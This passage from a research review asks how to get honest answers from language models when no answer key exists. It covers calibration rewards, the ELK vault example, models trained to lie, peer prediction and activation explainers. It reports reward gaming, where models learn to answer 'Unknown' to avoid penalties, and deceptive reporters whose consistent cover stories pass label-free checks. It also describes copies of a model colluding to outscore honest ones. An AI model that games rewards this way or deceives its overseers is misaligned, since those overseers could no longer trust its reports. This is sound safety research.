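which is correctness minus the squared error in confidence. Its average works out as *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and for one with an 80% chance, this gives:

| Stated confidence | 30% chance of being right | 80% chance of being right |
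|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

An honest report is best in both columns. The highest possible average is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence:

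| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding calibrated confidence lowered accuracy on the training task by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.69 under the new reward). Prompting that model to think about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

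The results on new tasks are less reassuring. An average error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers. When it gave several answers to a question and only one could be right, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

### When giving up earns more

If the penalty for misjudged confidence is too large relative to the reward for correctness, a model can score better by giving up than by answering honestly. If a developer doubles the penalty, an honest answer with probability *p* of being correct earns 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. At a 30% chance, it earns −0.12, while a deliberately useless answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the reward contains only the confidence penalty, giving up is at least as good on every question, because the useless answer is perfectly calibrated.

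Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to exploit this. These are some of the accuracies for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The reading questions had two of their source paragraphs removed at random, and the maths columns come from two different datasets:

| Reward | Easy reading questions | Hard reading questions | Easy DeepMath problems | Hard BigMath problems |
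|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Correctness minus confidence penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0% | 31.9% |
| Confidence penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the models that had an incentive to give up learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard reading questions, as the calculation predicts. The reward that Damani and colleagues used, in the second row, didn't have this effect.

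The incentive doesn't fully determine what a model learns. The doubled penalty wiped out accuracy on DeepMath but had almost no effect on BigMath, even on hard problems where giving up should have earned more reward. A reward can also reduce accuracy without encouraging a model to give up. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe against this kind of gaming still cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33%.

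"Unknown" is sometimes the right response, especially when the relevant paragraph is missing. But these models also responded "Unknown" to questions they could have answered. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should respond "Unknown" with full confidence or guess with very low confidence.

### Where forced certainty does harm

A model cannot find the answers to some questions, such as when someone's birthday is if nobody has published it, or what a document says on a missing page. Any definite answer to such a question is a guess, and rewarding certainty removes the only sign that it is one. Web search and larger models will reduce the number of these questions, but Kalai and colleagues expect some to remain.

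Other questions have answers that the model doesn't know. These are harder to handle because, from the outside, a one-off fact the model never learned can look just like one it knows well. Kalai's birthday is a simple example. The BoolQ results show a similar problem in training, where reinforcing the student's own predictions left it performing worse than a weak teacher.

Many questions about values will never have an outcome that settles them, so a proper scoring rule can't score the answers. A model that reports 95% confidence in a contested political opinion will never be corrected. Canavan and colleagues' test, which mixed maths with politics, suggests that label-free methods are prone to producing this kind of confidence.

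Rewarding certainty makes the most sense for questions with settled answers that the model probably knows, such as many of the science questions in SciQ. Someone still has to identify those questions, and Lang and colleagues needed a set of known answers to train a model to do it.

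## Could a model that intends to mislead satisfy these objectives?

A model may give a confident wrong answer by mistake, or it may do so despite knowing the right answer. These cases are hard to tell apart with label-free objectives, because a model that misleads carefully can be as confident and consistent as a knowledgeable model that answers honestly.

### Two ways to answer a question

In the camera example from Christiano and colleagues, an imaginary AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers.

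Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training if people labeled every case correctly. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. If people make labeling mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

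The simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, so a person who checks its answer against the footage will agree with it. Its answers will be confident whenever the footage would leave a person in no doubt, and about as consistent as people's beliefs usually are. The simulator can give these answers without intending to deceive, but a model that did intend to deceive could give exactly the same ones.

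### A false story that passes the tests

Suppose the thief has taken the diamond and the camera now plays old footage of it. This table compares the truth with a cover story in which nothing happened:

| Claim | Truth | Cover story |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault. | False | True |
| The diamond is not in the vault. | True | False |
| The camera feed is live. | False | True |
| The camera feed is not live. | True | False |

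The footage shows a diamond, so if the feed is live, the diamond must be in the vault. Both accounts obey this rule. Now suppose a model gives 99% to every claim that its account calls true and 1% to every claim that it calls false, and tells the same story each time someone asks:

| Objective | Truth | Cover story |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss (CCS) | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence loss (CCS) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
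| Entropy per claim | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Agreement among ten samples | 100% | 100% |
| Logical contradictions | 0 | 0 |

The scores match because none of these formulas depends on which account is true. Adding claims on which both accounts are correct, such as that the vault door is steel, wouldn't make the scores differ.

Mutual predictability could favour one account over the other, because it depends on the model's predictions. Suppose ICM labels the claim "The diamond is in the vault" for 100 nights. The footage shows a diamond every night, but on one night it is fake. If the model predicts labels as a person watching the footage would, it might give "true" a probability of 95% for that night. The incorrect label, "true", then adds ln 0.95 = −0.05 to the score, while the correct label, "false", adds ln 0.05 = −3.0, so the incorrect label scores higher. If the model's predictions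 draw on its knowledge of the theft instead, the correct label scores higher. The objective therefore favours whichever account the model tends to give, and the overseers don't know which one that is.

So none of these objectives rules out the cover story. A second model's agreement wouldn't either, since the two models could share the mistake or collude. Someone could rule it out by opening the vault, but only for that night. A known answer helps choose between the two reporters only if it comes from a case in which the footage would have fooled a person.

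### Would stricter checks help?

Christiano and colleagues considered checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent across situations. For example, someone might tamper with the camera on two nearly identical nights, visibly on one and invisibly on the other. A simple human simulator would report tampering only on the first night, which should look suspicious. But a reporter could learn to anticipate such comparisons and play what they call the "look consistent game". They suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, but they say this argument is far from conclusive. Keeping a false story consistent across a huge number of possible comparisons might take more computation than answering honestly.

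Other proposals penalise a reporter for being complex or slow, because the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning while the translator may only need to look something up. But if the predictor's model of the world is much larger and more detailed than a person's, the translator could be more complex or slower than the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also considers rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A dishonest reporter could satisfy this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the many stories that fit the footage.

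*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling the model how reliable its evaluator is. In the experiment, a model checked people's answers to one-digit sums, and the reward partly favored accepting wrong answers. Each prompt included a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When tested with a label for a stricter evaluator than any in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, although three of the nine runs stayed sycophantic. This is encouraging, but the reward still used the correct sums. A model could also learn to imitate a stricter evaluator, and a convincing enough false answer would still fool that evaluator.

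### Mistake, role-play or deception?

The cover story could have at least three causes:

| Cause | Does the model represent the theft? | What should change its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error: the model and its overseers all think the feed is live | No | Better evidence about the feed |
| Simulated character: the model answers as a guard who trusts the camera would | Possibly | A prompt that calls for a different speaker |
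| Deception: the model wants its overseers to think the diamond is safe | Yes | A change in what the overseers know or might do |

The answers and their label-free scores can be identical in all three cases. It matters which case applies because no elicitation method can fix a shared error if the model never detected the theft.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. It compares this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, that suggests a habit rather than a plan. Researchers can likewise vary what they tell a model about its overseers and see whether its answers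 change.

This is harder with language models because they play roles readily. A model in a fictional scenario may be following an instruction to act like a liar, without trying to make anyone believe anything. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt can appear to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts the model's answer elsewhere may be honest in its new context.

### Would a few extra bits be enough?

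If Burns is right that a model contains only a few truth-like features, the problem is much smaller. Choosing one of *N* candidate features takes log₂ *N* bits of information, so 8 candidates need 3 bits and 1,024 need 10. Ten questions with known answers would be enough to choose from 1,024 candidates if each question eliminated half of those remaining.

Burns guessed that one to three bits of information might be enough and proposed a way to supply them without labels. On questions that no human can answer, a feature that tracks human opinion should stay near 50%, while one that tracks a more knowledgeable model's beliefs should be confident. This could work where people know they can't answer, but it fails in the vault example, where the fake footage makes people confident too. It could also select a feature that is confident for some other reason, such as tracking an ideology.

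There may also be far too many candidates. Suppose a model represented 100 unrelated facts along 100 separate directions. A probe could count either side of each direction as true and still give every statement and its negation opposite scores, so there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible probes. Choosing the right one would take 100 bits of information, as many as labelling every fact. Real models probably don't keep facts so separate, but they might group them, for example by which political party accepts them. The candidates would also include the simulated people and groups that Farquhar and colleagues warned about. One of these could resemble the model and be wrong only about the question at hand.

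Extra bits of information are still useful if the list of candidates is short. But they must come from questions on which the candidates disagree and to which someone knows the answers.

### Models trained to answer falsely

Researchers can test part of this by training a model to give false answers to questions whose true answers they know. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic error when it named Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 23 + 45 = 78.

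In the hardest test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. A probe that had learned Bob's errors had an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts had 0.87. The figures below show how much of that gap each probe recovered:

| Probe | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct labels (best method) | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
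| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Principal component | All questions | 36% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

In a separate test with training questions of every difficulty, the best probe recovered 89%. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's own prompts recovered 98%, so nearly all of the knowledge was there.

The last two rows matter most for label-free elicitation, since the point of these methods is that they can train on questions nobody can answer. Training on such questions made them much worse, and they still needed Alice's labels to tell which side was true. The results also depended on prompt wording. With Mistral, the principal component trained on all questions recovered 35% of the gap with one prompt format and nothing with a mixture of formats. It recovered 67% when every prompt in the mixture ended by asking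 if the statement was factually correct.

The label-free probes had one advantage. When trained only on Alice's easy questions, they rarely switched to Bob's answers, whereas probes trained on correct labels sometimes did in the models' later layers.

Later experiments trained models to hide other kinds of information. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to give clues to a secret word without saying it. Both questioning the model and examining its internals could reveal the word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by much the same team, trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The best techniques for uncovering the secret involved writing the start of a reply and having the model continue it. *Split Personality Training*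 (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, rather than training an external tool to read its activations.

### Falsehoods that researchers didn't plant

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know more than they usually say. The test used 90 questions generated by GPT-5.2, with more than 1,500 associated facts. Over ten replies to each question, one of the models revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on honest replies about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The training data didn't mention the censored topics, so the model must already have known the additional facts.

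Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also helped, so some of the successful methods may have weakened the censorship rather than made the models more honest. No method removed every false answer. GPT-4.1 mini supplied the facts and another model checked them, so the answer key may contain errors. The researchers also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which probably made the knowledge easier to elicit.

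The censored models were good at recognising their own falsehoods. When a prompt presented a censored model's reply as another model's work, the model judged it almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking the models to confess worked less well, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. Training such a model on the majority vote among its own answers could suppress its occasional honest answers.

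### What this says about a strategic model

Quirky models can give false answers while a simple probe still finds the right ones. This is evidence that training a model to say something false doesn't have to erase what it knows. But the training may have left the knowledge unusually easy to find. Most of the experiments changed the models only slightly, and when Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the share that the best probe recovered fell from 76% to 69%.

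A quirky model also has no apparent reason to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues compare this kind of behaviour to an opossum playing dead, which is a fixed response to a cue. A model that plans a deception may work very differently inside, so a detector that works on quirky models may fail on it. Such a model might also behave honestly during tests, and a probe's record on test questions would then be a poor guide to how reliable the probe is later.

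The censored models are more realistic because their falsehoods come from commercial training. But they may also be responding to a cue, the sensitive topic, and their occasional truthful answers suggest that lying is an imperfect habit more than a careful plan. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Without them, nobody can test whether a probe that recovers the truth despite Bob's errors would also recover it when a model lies deliberately.

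## Can scores make honest answers pay without an answer key?

A false cover story can score as well as the truth on confidence and coherence. Another approach changes what a respondent gains by telling one. Economists have long studied how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check, such as product reviews. In peer prediction, the payment depends on how much a respondent's answer helps predict other people's answers.

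### Why not pay for agreement?

Paying people to agree discourages them from reporting unusual experiences. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. Even after one buyer has a bad experience, the chance that the next buyer has a good one is about 54%. A buyer who is paid only for matching the next review therefore has an incentive to claim a good experience.

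Their method treats each report as a forecast of another buyer's report and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. A report of a bad experience becomes a 54% forecast that the other buyer will report a good one, and a report of a good experience becomes a 71% forecast. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what the other buyer reports. For a buyer who had a bad experience, the average scores are:

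- honest report: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69
- false report: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honest answers now earn more than dishonest ones, and adding a constant to every score can make the payments positive. But whoever runs the scheme needs to know how common good products are and how often each type of product disappoints.

### A worked example

Other versions pay for the improvement in the forecast. If A and B answer the same question, A earns

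ln P(B's answer given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

The average of this payment is the mutual information between their answers, here in nats because it uses natural logarithms.

Suppose that when both are honest, they both say yes 40% of the time, both say no 40% of the time, and differ 20% of the time, equally often in each direction. B says yes half the time overall, but 80% of the time when A says yes. A match therefore earns A ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and a mismatch earns ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The average is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19 nats. The table compares this with a scheme that pays 1 point for each match:

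| What A and B do | A's average pay for matching | A's average pay for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| A always says yes, B is honest | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| A swaps yes and no, B is honest | 0.20 | −0.64 |
| Both always say yes | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both swap yes and no | 0.80 | 0.19 |

Always saying yes is the best joint strategy when A and B are scored on plain agreement, but it scores zero under peer prediction because B's answer is already certain. This depends on the score being calculated from how A and B actually answer. If it were still calculated as though they answered honestly, every match would score 0.47, more than twice the honest average.

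### Asking for predictions or asking more questions

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know in advance how likely each answer is. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Each answer then earns

ln(actual share of respondents who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30% of people say yes and the average prediction was 20%, each yes earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Honesty pays because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think, so they should expect their answer to be more common than others predict. The method needs many respondents, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes, because it compares the predictions with the actual shares.

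Multi-task versions use answers to many similar questions. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes one that gives 1 point if two people's answers to the same question match, then subtracts the chance that their answers to different questions would match. In the example, honest answers earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and always saying yes earns 1 − 1 = 0.

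Basing rewards directly on mutual information is harder, because no formula can estimate the usual measure without bias from a finite number of answers (*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, 2026). *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) instead uses the determinant of the table of joint answers, which is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15 here. The determinant is zero if either person ignores the questions. On average, no strategy earns more than honesty, whatever the other person does. But swapping yes and no changes only the determinant's sign, which doesn't affect the reward, so swapping earns as much as honesty.

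### What does the guarantee cover?

A scheme is incentive compatible if honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no respondent can score higher on average by lying when everyone else is honest. The proofs usually assume a shared prior, which means that before anyone sees their own evidence, everyone agrees on how likely each combination of answers is.

Honesty is one of several equilibria. If B always says yes, A's answer can't improve the forecast, so A gains nothing by thinking about the question. If both swap yes and no, either one would earn less by being the only one to return to honesty. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) uses the fact that processing an answer can't add information to it. So no rule for altering honest answers can increase their mutual information, but swapping yes and no preserves all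 of it.

Respondents can get around this limit by basing their reports on something other than their honest answers. In an example from Gao and colleagues, students grade essays by length or grammatical errors, which they can judge at a glance. In the yes-or-no example, suppose A and B both say yes whenever the question has an even number of letters. If half the questions do, their answers always match and each scores ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats, more than three times the average for honest answers.

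Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for any scheme that uses only people's reports, without information about how their evidence is distributed. When respondents have several kinds of evidence to choose from, such a scheme can't guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward. In some experiments, people reported honestly, but in another they settled on uninformative answers.

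### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to written answers. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, which they call the expert, acts as the scorer. The method takes each pair of participants in turn:

1. It shows the scorer some earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question and the first participant's answer.
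2. It measures the log-probability that the scorer gives to the second participant's answer.
3. It repeats the measurement without showing any of the first participant's answers.
4. It adds the difference between the two to the first participant's score.

Their first theorem is that, with a shared prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The proof assumes that participants derive their reports from their honest answers, so it doesn't cover participants who choose reports by an unrelated rule, such as counting letters.

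Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic. Their second theorem lets priors differ, as long as participants and scorers draw them independently from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and scorers are both at least

(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀) / ε) × ln((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε + |*A*|/δ).

*I*₀ limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, *L*₀ limits how much the priors differ, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. ε is the most anyone could gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With *I*₀ = *L*₀ = 1, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 scorers. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

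In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions, one of them under instructions to deceive, and scored the answers with a model of only 135 million parameters. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on ratings from a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

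This is good evidence that peer prediction can undo a habit of lying when most participants are honest. It's weaker evidence that the method can bring out knowledge the original model didn't express, because the same training barely changed an ordinary Llama model.

### Are weak scorers better?

Qiu and colleagues also compared peer prediction with asking a model to judge each answer directly. The judges did worse than guessing at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the scorer. The researchers suggest that a weak scorer relies more on the participant's answer because it can't answer the question itself, so a misleading answer does more damage to its forecast.

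Larger scorers did worse at identifying correct answers. This table shows how scores correlated with correctness for participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. But with the largest scorer, peer prediction tended to give higher scores to wrong answers. Scorer size didn't have a consistent effect on detecting deception either. For 7-billion-parameter Qwen participants, a 0.5-billion-parameter scorer ranked the honest copy above the deceptive one on 80% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter scorer did so on 44%, and a 7-billion-parameter scorer on 74%.

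Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 for maths, 0.02 for humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a scorer by testing candidates on questions with known answers. That is sensible, but a scorer that works on maths may fail on other subjects.

### What if several models lie?

The theorems cover a participant who lies alone. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't address collusion, and their experiments suggest that collusion can work. With four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them. The deceptive copies had been instructed to lie, so they didn't need to plan together.

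A much smaller scorer, with 0.36 billion parameters, did better. It generally favoured honest answers, although results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. Peer prediction also worked in tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, so it doesn't always just reward the majority, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that it won't.

Training can also break the guarantee's assumption that one participant changes while the others stay honest. If developers use copies of one model as all the participants, an update changes every copy at once.

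### Using the truth serum as a reward

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applied the Bayesian truth serum to samples from a single model. After a user stated an opinion, a 3-billion-parameter model answered a true-or-false question 64 times. Each time, it also predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The 64 samples served as the respondents, and their scores as the rewards.

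On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Fine-tuning on correct answers worked slightly better and used about one-eightieth of the computing power. The results were weaker on four other models. Of these, only Phi-3 had a statistically significant drop on these questions, and only with one of two prompts. The researchers had also used correct answers to choose which version of Phi-3 to keep. In a separate test with repeated pressure, all five models held their positions longer, though the gain wasn't statistically significant for two of them.

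The reward has the same weaknesses as the yes-or-no example. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a model that swaps every answer earns as much reward as an honest one, and they rely on the model being mostly honest to begin with. If all 64 samples give and confidently predict the same answer, each earns zero and the model learns nothing, so it can get stuck giving that answer. Two runs ended up giving the same answer to every question. Their sycophancy scores looked excellent because the answer also stayed the same under pressure, and only their accuracy revealed the problem.

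The theory also poorly predicted which rewards would work. A variant called Robust BTS, whose guarantee holds for as few as three respondents, didn't significantly reduce sycophancy. Rewarding only the predictions, which in theory shouldn't favour any answer, reduced it by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward. The researchers can't explain this. They ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

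### Do similar models meet the assumptions?

Models trained on similar data probably come closer to sharing a prior than people do, and samples from one model come closer still. But that similarity also makes them more likely to share errors. If A and B agree 80% of the time because they learned from the same misleading textbook, honest answers still earn 0.19 nats. The scheme works as intended, since both models report what they believe, but their answers are false. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. The mutual predictability score in ICM has the same weakness.

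A better-informed model may also score lower. In theory, it can score well because someone who knows the right answer to a tricky question can often guess which mistake others will make. But the scorer has to connect the right answer with that mistake. If it predicts that similar models will give similar answers, it may give a higher score to a model that repeats the popular mistake. This could partly explain the negative correlation on general knowledge, though Qiu and colleagues didn't test this.

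### Would spot checks work better?

If trusted people can answer some of the questions, developers can check a random sample of answers and give a fixed reward for the rest. Gao and colleagues compared this scheme with a hybrid that uses peer prediction for the unchecked answers.

Suppose a student would give up 0.05 points to avoid the effort of a careful answer, but a careful answer scores 0.5 points more than a careless one when a teacher checks it. If all unchecked answers get the same fixed score, the student does better by being careful when the probability of a check, *p*, satisfies 0.5*p* > 0.05. Checking just over 10% of answers is therefore enough, whatever the other students do.

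Now suppose that unchecked answers earn 1 point for matching another student's. Careful answers match 80% of the time, while answers based on essay length always match. For everyone to earn more by being careful, the checks must also make up for the extra matches:

0.5*p* − 0.05 > 0.2(1 − *p*).

This requires checking about 36% of answers. Peer prediction makes things worse because it rewards the shortcut. Gao and colleagues prove that the hybrid needs at least as many checks as the simpler scheme if the shortcut is an equilibrium that scores higher than honesty when checks and effort are ignored. They show that this applies to a wide range of peer prediction schemes under natural conditions. The comparison leaves out the original Bayesian truth serum and schemes that need to know the distribution of people's evidence, so it doesn't directly cover the method of Qiu and colleagues. But that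 method would have the same problem if models coordinated on a feature of the question.

Developers who have some trusted answers should therefore try spot checks first. A teacher can grade any essay, so students can't tell which ones will be checked. When nobody can answer the hardest questions, developers can check only the easier ones, and a model that can tell the two apart could answer honestly only on the easier ones. Peer prediction can still score answers to the hardest questions, but the scores can't show whether the models have learned to answer honestly or to follow another rule that earns at least as high a score.

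## What happens when auditors are tuned without ground truth?

Peer prediction scores a model's own answers. Another approach is to have an auditor examine the model and report what it knows, wants or hides. Some auditors are AI agents that question a model over many turns, form hypotheses about its behaviour and write a report. Others, called explainers, are language models that take another model's activations as input and describe in English what those activations represent. Developers can train both kinds by rewarding good reports, but if nobody knows what the audited model is hiding, the reward can't depend on whether a report is true.

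### How a false report can score well

Suppose an auditor reports that a model secretly favours Russia in policy discussions, and the report is false. It could still score well on each of these signals:

| Signal | How the false report could score well | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between audit runs | Every run misreads the same replies | The auditor's reports |
| The auditor's confidence | The auditor claims to be 99% sure | The auditor's reports |
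| A judge's opinion | The report is detailed and quotes replies that look suspicious | The judge's beliefs |
| Rebuilding an activation from its description | The activation comes from a text about Russia, so mentioning Russia helps | The model's activations |
| Predicting later behaviour | The model does criticise sanctions, but for another reason | The model's behaviour |

Only the last two signals compare the report with facts about the audited model. Predicting behaviour is the better check, because many false reports would fail it. But two explanations can predict the same behaviour. A model might criticise sanctions because it favours Russia, or because its training text included writing by many economists who oppose them. Only carefully chosen questions would distinguish these explanations.

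An auditor may also make good predictions without using what it sees of the model's internals. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites research by Adam Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. In that research, several tools that read activations gave no advantage over the transcript alone.

A judge's opinion is useful only if the judge can recognise good work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on a similarly hard-to-check task, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers' preferences served as the answer key. To make the key more reliable, the team had researchers discuss their disagreements, then kept only strong preferences, with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree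 with the key on 77% of the remaining 92 pairs.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 may be little better than chance. Judging an audit is a different task, and a judge that could question the audited model might do better. But a judge with 60% accuracy would reward the worse of two reports 40% of the time. If its mistakes consistently favoured dramatic findings, the auditor would learn to produce such findings.

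### Why most accusations can be wrong

Suppose developers audit 1,000 models, of which 10 hide something. The auditor catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly accuses 10% of the other 990:

| Verdict | Models that hide something | Models that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Cleared | 2 | 891 | 893 |

Only 8 of the 107 accusations (about 7.5%) are right, because innocent models far outnumber guilty ones. For half of the accusations to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%. Developers without ground truth would see only the totals in the last column, which don't show how many accusations are wrong.

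Suppose they reward decisive verdicts, with 1 point for accusing or clearing a model and nothing for "unclear". This auditor earns 1,000 points. A more careful auditor with the same evidence might call the 107 suspicious models unclear and recommend a closer look, but would earn only 893. An auditor that cleared every model without examining any would also earn 1,000, and 99% of its verdicts would be right. A reward for low entropy would hide the problem too, because claiming to be 99% sure of an accusation scores better than reporting the honest probability of 7.5%.

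A second audit helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. On average, the two audits would then agree in accusing 6.4 of the models that hide something and 9.9 of those that don't, so 39% of their joint accusations would be right. If the second audit repeats every mistake, both accuse the same 107 models and the share of correct accusations stays at 7.5%. A reward for agreement favours the second case because the two audits never disagree.

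### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained explainers without any labels for what the activations mean. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the audited model. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces an activation of its own, *ĥ*. The basic reward for the verbaliser is

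−‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

which rises as the squared distance between the two activations falls. Training also adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*. The researchers measure success on a scale where 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their explainers reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can earn this reward without being true or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy out the text that produced the activation. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some early runs that skipped this step degenerated into garbled text while their scores rose. When the step was included, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so there was little sign of a private code.

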